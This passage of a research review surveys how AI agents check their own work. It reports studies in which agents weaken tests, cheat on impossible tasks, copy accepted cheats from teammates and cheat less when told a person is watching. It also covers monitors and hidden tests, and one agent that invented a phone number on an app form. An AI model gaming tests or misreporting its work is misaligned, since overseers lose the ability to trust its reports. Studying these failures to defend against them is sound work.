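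An agent's own tests would probably help less than the developers' tests, which were correct and also revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on. None of these studies compares agents that maintain their own test suite with agents that don't. In SWE-Milestone, the models with the best scores ran tests a moderate amount, while one model that rarely ran tests and one that ran them constantly both did worse. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't show whether the tests were any good.

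Outdated saved tests can also do harm. In another BOBA-Bench chain, two requests changed how a program should print certain text, and Claude Fable 5 made the changes correctly. The project's old tests still required a colon that the new format left out. Two requests after the first change, Fable 5 saw those tests fail, mistook the missing colon for a bug and put it back, so the program no longer met either earlier request. All 87 tests in the project then passed. Agents that maintain their own test suite would have to update old tests whenever the requirements change, or later sessions may undo correct work in the same way.

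## Investigations of agents that satisfy the test but not the task

An agent that writes its own tests can get a passing result without completing the task. It can write a test so easy that incorrect work passes, weaken a test that its work fails, or report success without running any tests.

The cause is often an honest mistake. For example, an agent that has misunderstood the rounding rule may "correct" a test that rightly expects 6 cents of tax. But training can also teach an agent to take shortcuts, since a shortcut that passes the test earns the same reward as real work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the model of that name, describes a tendency to hack rewards in early experiments and warns that training can reinforce it, raising scores without improving the work. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, treats writing a test that can't fail and claiming success without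 a passing run as separate faults. An unsupported claim doesn't change any score, but it misleads whoever reads it.

### How often agents bend a test

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of how often this happens on difficult work. Six models, each in two harnesses, wrote programs for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures deform. Of their 926 submissions, 249 failed an independent check. AI judges then read the records of these failures to see what went wrong in the agents' own testing.

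In 73% of the 249 failures, the agent's tests left out relevant cases. In 28.5%, the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the program. In 12%, the agent had changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit a wrong program. Those 30 failures are about 3% of all submissions, but the judges didn't check the successful submissions for this behavior. The labels are also uncertain, since the three initial judges fully agreed on only 104 of the failures and another model settled the rest.

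Ordinary programming shows even less of this behavior. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened the work of four coding agents and found no disabled tests, and no case where an agent's version passed its tests but failed the original ones. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) examined 114,134 accepted changes to 391 Java projects. Changes made with an agent's help added more tests, and altered or deleted fewer existing ones, than changes made by people alone. The sample excludes changes that the projects rejected, perhaps because of weakened tests.

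Agents cheat much more when honest work can't pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by altering tests to contradict the task description, so any pass is a cheat. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of these tasks, based on real software repairs, although it was told to stop and report faulty tests. Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that, on short programming problems of the same kind, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 2.8%.

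These tasks are artificial, but an agent can create the same situation for itself by writing a verifier that rejects everything, as many agents did on VerifierBench. The agent then has to repair the verifier, report the problem or cheat.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also make it impossible to determine how long a task an agent can finish. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the agent improves its score by exploiting a fault in the evaluation or by using a strategy that the task disallows. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts.

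| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Dropping the cheating attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the interval extends to more than five working years. Counting those attempts as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have completed some of the tasks without cheating. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

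The last row shows the situation of a firm that relies on an agent's own tests, because the firm counts undetected cheating as success. For this model, that would inflate METR's usual figure more than twentyfold.

### Training against four kinds of verifier

Developers face the same problem when they train agents, because a model in training makes many attempts against the same verifier. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reports on four kinds of verifier it used to train coding agents.

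The simplest verifier was a test suite taken from a real software project. During training, the model's pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passes came from shortcuts. The team added a monitor that checked the record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspected shortcuts. Averaged over three benchmarks, passes with a suspected shortcut fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, and clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. However, the same monitor was also used to identify clean passes, so any pass that used a shortcut it couldn't recognise would have been counted as clean.

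For web pages, where tests can't check appearance, the team used a model with a checklist as the judge. When the judge read only the code and screenshots, the model under training learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. A judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this problem. Selecting training examples with that judge raised an intermediate model's score from 78 to 84 in a human evaluation.

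Users were the third kind of verifier. The team had a model label users' reactions in over half a million exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20% of the reactions were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since satisfied users mostly moved on to the next request. Training a model to avoid behaviour that users had rejected raised its score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on the same conversations. Users' reactions reflect what they wanted better than any test does, but they cover only work that the users have looked at.

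The last kind of evaluator was an agent that inspected a whole program, which is the closest to what an unattended project would need. Given up to four versions of a program, it had to pick the one that did best on the original project's tests. It succeeded 57.9% of the time with early instructions, 67.4% after the team improved them, and 59.6% with a still more detailed set. Some evaluators had repaired the program before grading it, run its own tests instead of writing new ones, or excused its failures.

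Training on attempts that this evaluator approved gave a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of randomly chosen attempts. Training on all the attempts, about twice as many, gave 24.8. The evaluator was therefore useful, but more data could replace it.

The Qwen Team conclude that no fixed verifier stays adequate as an agent improves, so developers must keep improving the two together. Their monitor is good evidence for this, because they updated it throughout training as an agent found new shortcuts. The evidence is weaker for evaluator agents, which the team propose training alongside the agents they judge. In these experiments, they only rewrote the instructions and compared different models. The model usually stays the same during a single project, so the verifier doesn't have to check a steadily stronger agent. But a firm that switches to a newer model would have reason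 to retest its old verifiers.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Large projects use many agents, which read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads this way in 17 preregistered experiments. The experiments used six commercial models, but most of the 20,111 agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade bypassing the test and allowed the agent to stop and report it.

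When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

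In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels showing which code had been accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others did so 2% of the time. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

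How an agent responds to an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model that Vaid tested became more likely to cheat. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, which tested older models and a different kind of cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of cheat from a teammate in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, and GPT-5.5 almost never did. A firm can't safely assume that a model that avoided one kind of cheat will avoid another.

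When Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, the reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. In projects where agents check other agents, a good reviewer can therefore keep bad work out of the product without stopping the next agent from trying the same thing. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

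Starting with a fresh agent may limit the spread of cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. Fresh agents that received only the earlier agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. The harnesses that run for days already restart agents in this way, but they also let the new agents read the shared code, which may still contain an old cheat.

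### Hidden tests and locked tests

The most direct remedy is to hide the tests from the agent. When Zhong and colleagues did this, cheating fell to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the normal versions of the tasks because they lost useful feedback. One compromise is to show the agent some tests and hide others, as MirrorCode does.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden ones checked features in combination. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's scores on the hidden ones were 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More rounds of work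 didn't reliably close the gap.

Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but it also includes cases where the agent tried but failed to make features work together. In the invoicing program, discounts and returns might each pass their own tests, but the program might still refund the wrong amount for an item returned from a discounted order. The firm needs to know about both kinds of failure, and hidden tests expose them.

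Locking the tests is easier because the agent still gets feedback from them but can't change them. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, this preserved honest performance and stopped agents from altering tests, but not from cheating in other ways. In Ghosh's main experiments, the Claude models cheated only in the program itself, so locking the tests would not have prevented any of their cheating. Locking also makes wrong or outdated tests harder to correct, which may give an agent more reason to cheat.

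It therefore helps to let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

### Separate agents for writing and testing

If a project has no supplied tests, a second agent could write the hidden ones. Sion and April (2026) tried this arrangement in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Who Verifies the Builder?*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications and wrote its own tests. A second copy of the model, in a fresh context, wrote tests from the specification before seeing the code, then added more after reading it. Sion and April ran both sets of tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults.

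The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults, and the separate tester's caught 95.4%. The builder had usually programmed the missed behaviour correctly but never tested it, so a later change could have broken it unnoticed. Unlike the builder, the tester also asked about points the specification left open. On the invoicing job, such a tester might ask, before anyone had written the code, how to round the tax.

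The separate tester's tests would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs, even after Sion and April corrected a fault in their own harness. Under 1% of the tests were truly wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a program. The problem was worse for the suites that models wrote from the requests alone in BOBA-Bench. All the programs that Sonnet built for Sion and April were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether a separate tester catches an agent's real mistakes or its cheating.

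The finite element experiment comes closer to that. One agent wrote the program, and another tested it without seeing the source code, keeping its tests from round to round. Only the tester could approve the result. With GPT-6 Astra writing and Claude Fable 5.1 testing, the estimated chance of getting a task right three times in a row was 88.8%. When each model wrote a program in one go, without running it, Astra scored 68.8% and Fable 79.4%. In one task with the roles reversed, Fable's program matched a known solution almost perfectly. Astra then shifted the whole boundary of the simulated object by the same amount, which should have moved every point equally. It found a point that moved wrongly.

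The pair had more computation and could run code, and the study didn't test either model alone under the same conditions. The best single agent in the study, Claude Opus 5, reached 78.8% when it could run and revise its code. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from separating the roles, but the experiment can't show how much.

It is less clear whether the tester should be a different model. Sion and April found that GPT-5.5 caught no more faults than the builder's own tests, though it may have been a weaker tester. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. A review by the original model in a fresh session was not significantly better than one in the same session. But one review by the original model plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by the original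 found 42.7%. Two reviews by the strongest other model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may come from that model's ability. The origin of some of Song's session records is also uncertain.

Models may favour their own mistakes when they judge by reading. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from closely related models, and *Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar bias on questions about medical images. But *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that when a program could confirm a correction was right, models accepted corrections to their own drafts about as readily as a fresh model did. A different model as judge is probably most useful for reports and other work that no program can check. For software, the evidence is stronger for a tester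 that starts from the specification in a fresh context.

### Human spot checks

A person can't read everything that agents produce in a week, but could read a sample. Suppose 10 of a project's 100 parts are bad. Someone who examines five parts at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one bad part, and would have to examine 25 to raise that chance to 95%. This assumes they recognise a bad part when they see it. Spot checks are therefore better at revealing that a project has a widespread problem than at finding every fault.

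Agents may also behave differently when they expect their work to be checked. On 60 impossible tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times under Ghosh's normal instructions and 6 times when also told that a person would review the work. A notice that the session was being recorded had the same effect, and a plain rule against that kind of cheating reduced the count to one. A rule isn't always enough, though, since Vaid's instructions also forbade cheating and most agents still copied a cheat that had been accepted.

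Ghosh also found that asking the agents for a final report on what they had changed and why made a person's check more useful. When asked, the agents disclosed all 55 of their cheats. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52.

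## Trials and observations of agents in open-ended work

Hidden tests, spot checks and separate testers can show whether work meets its requirements. In open-ended work, someone first has to decide what the requirements are, which matter most, and how much time and money to spend on each. Researchers have studied how well agents make these decisions in programming and AI research, mostly by asking experts to judge the results.

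### Code that a maintainer would accept

A project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, might reject a change even if it passes every test. Cognition built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure this. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer listed what a change would need before they would merge it into the official code.

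Some of these criteria are blockers, which a change must meet, and the rest affect only the score. If criterion *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and the change earns a share *g*ᵢ of it, then

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{if the change meets every blocker} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

FrontierCode uses hidden tests to check what the program does, and a model adapts them if the agent has chosen different function names. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch, and a model judges the style. FrontierCode also runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they must fail. This exposes tests that pass regardless of what the program does, though it can't show whether the tests cover enough.

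In one task, the agent had to send every warning message through a new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first through the function and printed the others directly. The program's output was correct, so no test of its behaviour could catch the mistake. But if a developer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each would end up there, a fault the maintainer had made a blocker.

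Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more blockers, and puts more emphasis on requirements that the request doesn't state. For example, when a user reports a fault in one part of a program, the agent should notice the same fault in a related part. On the invoicing job, that could mean correcting the rounding on credit notes when the firm has complained only about invoices.

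| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Each score is an average across attempts, and no attempt can earn more than 100%, so the score is also the minimum share of attempts in which a model met every blocker. Opus 5.5 met them all in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and perhaps in many more. The weaker models fell much further behind on the new version, perhaps because of the unstated requirements or simply because the tasks were larger.

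FrontierCode's standard may also be stricter than the one maintainers normally apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found edge cases that the projects' own solutions had missed.

On Senior SWE-Bench, another programming benchmark, the model with the best test results of the four listed came last when design and taste also counted. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives each model one score for solving the task and a lower one that also includes design and taste. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on the first, 56.8%, and the lowest on the second, 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 went from 46.5% to 29.1%.

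### Open-world evaluations

A maintainer can list in advance what one change needs, but such a list is hard to write for longer and messier jobs. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues propose studying these jobs a few at a time. Researchers give an agent a real task that would take a person days or weeks, help it past incidental obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, and then read the record of what it did. Kapoor and colleagues founded a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly, with 17 researchers from universities, government, industry and non-profit groups.

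Like project reports, one or two such trials can't establish a success rate. It is also hard to tell how much of the result came from the agent and how much from the help it had, but the records show where an agent goes wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed ten earlier cases. In one, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. A later version made a weekly profit, according to Anthropic, until journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded it to give everything away. In another case, an engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to reimplement Next.js, a toolkit for building websites, for $1,100, and reported that the new version covered 94% of the original. Later analyses found lasting security weaknesses and pointed out that the project relied heavily on tests people had already written. Carlini's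 compiler also relied on such tests.

CRUX's first trial was to publish an app in Apple's App Store. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a simple app for breathing exercises, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app within 45 minutes, for about $25. Apple approved it after ten days. The agent needed avoidable help once, when it couldn't find login details the researchers had already given it.

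Apple's review was the closest thing to a verifier in this trial, and the agent's work passed it despite several faults. The agent had made up the phone number on its application, the app's sound switch did nothing, and a screenshot in the store had formatting errors. The researchers did not notice the fake phone number until a later round of review.

The trial cost about $1,000, most of it spent on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. The researchers, not the agent, had chosen this wasteful interval. Partway through, the agent reorganised its checks without being asked, using subagents and shorter notes, and cut the cost from $35 to $3 an hour. At $35 an hour, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

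Kapoor and colleagues now recommend monitoring agents while they work, since reading the log afterwards may reveal a problem too late. They also recommend practice runs, a record of every human intervention, and a clear statement of what a trial should measure. People argued over Carlini's compiler and Cursor's browser partly because those trials lacked such a statement. Both were impressive evidence that agents can work productively for days, but people who tried to use them complained of basic failures, such as a compiler that couldn't compile a "hello world" program as supplied.

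### A research question and $3,000

A later CRUX trial tested an agent on AI research, which, unlike publishing an app, has no obvious finishing point. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the main question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They asked the papers' own authors to grade the agent's answers. Buntz covered the trial for R&D World in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

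The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to a conference, but conference reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The judges in the CRUX trial were authors who had spent months on the same questions, so they could assess the answers in much more depth. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

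Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions. The first was whether researchers can measure and adjust a language model's personality traits separately by changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and a separate allowance for experiments. It could start subagents, search the web, and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

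The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for a bug in the harness, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and close to their own, but abandoned too easily. On the personality question, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the alarm, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial changes to the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the intended kind could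 work, a conclusion one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

An AI reviewer had warned the agents about these problems. It saw only the finished draft, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. In BOBA-Bench, agents repaired far more of their mistakes when told which tests had failed. Here the reviews named specific weaknesses, such as hand-picked examples, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents also trusted one outside reviewing tool too much, the only one that had rated their early drafts favorably.

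This counts against the claim that a good enough verifier lets an agent finish anything. A rejected proof or a failing test usually gives the agent something specific to fix, but a rejected research paper may need a different experiment or a new idea, and more rounds of the same loop didn't produce one. The evidence about the reviewer is weaker, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything, like many of the verifiers in VerifierBench, would have looked just as good.

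The agents also managed their budgets badly. One spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the other spent 40%, although they could check the balance at any time and had been told to use what was left. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. In his software trials, Greenblatt also saw that agents tend to stop early.

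When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent made the opposite error. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. Its harness restarted it whenever it stopped early, which may explain the difference. Neither agent seems to have had much sense of what it could do with a given amount of money or time. Kirgis and colleagues suggest this is because models learn from text written by people, who work at a very different speed.

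The agents also became less reliable at following instructions over long projects. They acknowledged the rules on exploration time early on but later ignored them, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. A script that counts pages could easily prevent the page-limit violations.

The trial covered only two questions, and some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that they had failed to answer the question, which may have pushed the second one towards its negative conclusion. Better models have also appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. They had planned further trials with newer models, and a good paper from one of those would considerably change the overall evidence.

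### Research with a score

Agents do far better at research when each idea gets a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to find training methods that reduced each of ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception and telling users what they want to hear. These agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

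Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier results, proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five existing tests of the behaviour. For each test, the score uses the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$c = \frac{\text{new result} - \text{old result}}{1 - \text{old result}}$$

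Going from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, gives *c* = 0.5. The total is the geometric mean of these shares (the *n*th root of their product, for *n* tests). A method that improves the scores on three tests and leaves the fourth unchanged gets a total of zero, so an agent can't do well by specialising in one test.

The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on another test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they mostly held up in longer conversations designed to provoke the behaviour. When the agents had only one test to improve, the results didn't carry over like this. Even in this work, the quality of the verifier mattered a great deal, and people had chosen and validated the tests.

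Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for the same tests. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents. The people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, and the scoring was harsh on first attempts. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without also damaging the model's general abilities. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods were scored with some random error, the highest score would be more than two and a half standard deviations too high.

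Chen and colleagues see a division of labour rather than a direct contest between people and agents. People choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Each agent's model use costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to the result.

Even so, a few agents took shortcuts. Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, usually because an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

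### Judging research without trying it

Those agents rarely had to predict which idea was best, because they could try one and see. When experiments take weeks, an agent has to choose before it has results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment by showing models two proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both strong on ordinary agent tasks, were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

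The result may be partly due to luck. Random guessing would get at least 55 of 92 pairs right about 4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several models would do so is higher. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored a little below it. With so few pairs, that doesn't necessarily mean its judgment is worse than random guessing. But these results show no clear sign of progress, although models improved greatly at programming and mathematics over the same months.

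The researchers who set the human standard agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Agreement rose to 68% after they talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that people felt strongly about. The 77% applies to pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score. The models had no discussion, so the fairest reading is that they did worse than experts who had talked a question over, on the cases where those experts were surest. The experts might also be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed.

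*rTaste* (2026) used a different approach and found a similar weakness. Agents read a new paper, proposed five inexpensive follow-up experiments, predicted the results and picked the experiment they judged best. Their predictions were more accurate than a simple base rate, but there was no evidence that the experiment they picked was better than the first one they had written. An agent with a limited budget may therefore gain nothing from this kind of selection.

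*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write over 90,000 proposals from research published up to 2025, then compared the proposals with the papers that people published in 2026. The models identified the topics and methods that researchers would take up, but rarely the specific approaches. Resemblance to later papers is a questionable measure of quality, because an original idea would score badly. However, experts who didn't know which proposals came from an AI gave the lowest marks to the ideas that no human paper shared, so most of these don't seem to have been overlooked opportunities.

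An agent can make up for poor judgment of ideas with quick, reliable tests, as long as it has time to run enough of them. In 48 hours, an agent has time for at most 96 trials of half an hour each, but only one trial that takes two days. Chen and colleagues expect long trials to slow agents down on the more serious failures, some of which may appear only after a model has worked for days. They also point out that agents have no test to improve against when a failure is too new for anyone to have written one.

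### Laboratories' figures on their own use

AI companies have a strong incentive to use agents for open-ended research, and some publish figures on how much they do. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't measure who decided what to build. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work.

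Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. It may be hard to tell from the records whether the important decision came from Claude or from a conversation between two engineers the day before, so the rapid growth is probably more informative than the exact share.

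Google DeepMind instead counted the code changes that still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. In October it reported that about 88% did, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Suppose an engineer asks for a feature, the agent writes 500 lines, and the engineer sends it back once because it solved the wrong problem. The agent has written all of the code, but the change still counts toward the 88%. The two companies' figures could therefore describe quite similar ways of working.

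Some claims are harder to assess. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks, but left this out of the 81-page technical report on the model. Anthropic has also cited Claude's rising success rate in open-ended programming sessions, as judged by a language model.

Agents failed on two conference papers, even though they may already lead a quarter of the research at one of the leading laboratories. One possible explanation is that much of a laboratory's research comes with a score, such as how fast a model trains or how well it does on a benchmark. Such research is more like the work of Chen and colleagues' agents than the CRUX trial. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development comes with a score, and none of the companies' figures separates scored research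 from unscored research.

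## Evidence on replacing human labour

An agent saves a firm rather little if an employee has to check all its work. Suppose a person needs five days to write a report, or three days to check one written by an agent. Even if the agent costs nothing, the firm saves only two days of work. Whether agents replace people therefore depends on what the agents can do and how long their work takes to check.

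### When an agent is cheaper than a worker

A firm that gives a job to an agent pays for the agent, pays someone to check the result, and sometimes pays for a fault that the check missed. The agent is cheaper than the worker if

$$A + H + qL < W$$

where *A* is the cost of running the agent, *H* the cost of human checking, *q* the chance that a fault gets past the check, *L* the loss it then causes, and *W* what the worker would cost.

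In a hypothetical job, a person costs $2,400, an agent costs $250, and reviewing the agent's work costs $600. If one job in ten still has a fault after review, and that fault costs the firm $5,000, the expected loss is $500 and the agent's total cost is $1,350, so the firm uses the agent. If the fault would cost $20,000, the expected loss is $2,000 and the total is $2,850, so the firm keeps the worker, even though the agent is equally capable in both cases. Even a free agent would bring the second total down only to $2,600, which is still more than the worker costs.

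Workers make mistakes too, and a fair comparison has to count them. If the worker would cause the $20,000 loss on 5% of jobs, the worker's average cost per job is $3,400 including losses, and the agent is cheaper. With these numbers, the worker is cheaper only if their loss rate is below 2.25%. A firm would need records of several hundred jobs to tell a rate of 2% from one of 5%.

A trustworthy verifier written by the agent could lower both *H* and *q*, because the reviewer would have less to read and fewer faults to find. If it halved both in the expensive case, the total would fall to $1,550. But a reviewer can also stop checking the work simply because it passed the verifier. If the firm drops the review and the chance of a missed fault rises from 10% to 15%, the total goes up to $3,250.

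### Freelance projects

The best test of agents on complete paid jobs is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, including floor plans, animated advertisements, 3D models and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the work a professional delivered. The professionals took an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5, and the median price was $200.

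Human reviewers compare the professional's work with the agent's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. Three reviewers vote on each project, and they agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed criteria for each project, but these often failed to capture whether the job was done. For example, a design could satisfy every criterion and still look unprofessional.

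In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or 99 of the 240 projects, on the leaderboard of 10 November. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%.

The Center for AI Safety commented that the score was doubling every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and cheaper than people. That rate is right for the past year, but growth has to slow because two more doublings would take the score past 100%. The remaining projects may also be harder.

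A client with a new job would find the agent's work harder to judge than the index's reviewers did, because the client has no professional's version to compare it with. The index measures how often the work was good enough, but not how much it would cost a client to check.

Failed attempts also cost money. Suppose a client tries the agent first, checks the result, and hires a freelancer if it isn't good enough. If the check is perfect and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, this is cheaper than going straight to the freelancer when

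$$A + H < pW$$

At a success rate of 41.3%, the agent and the check together must cost less than $83 on a $200 job to save money on average, or less than $261 on a job at the index's average price of $633. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists spending limits for the July tests of $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Agents usually finished before reaching the limit, but a run that used all $150 would cost far more than it would be expected to save on the median job. In practice, a client can often predict which jobs an agent will do well, which makes saving money more likely.

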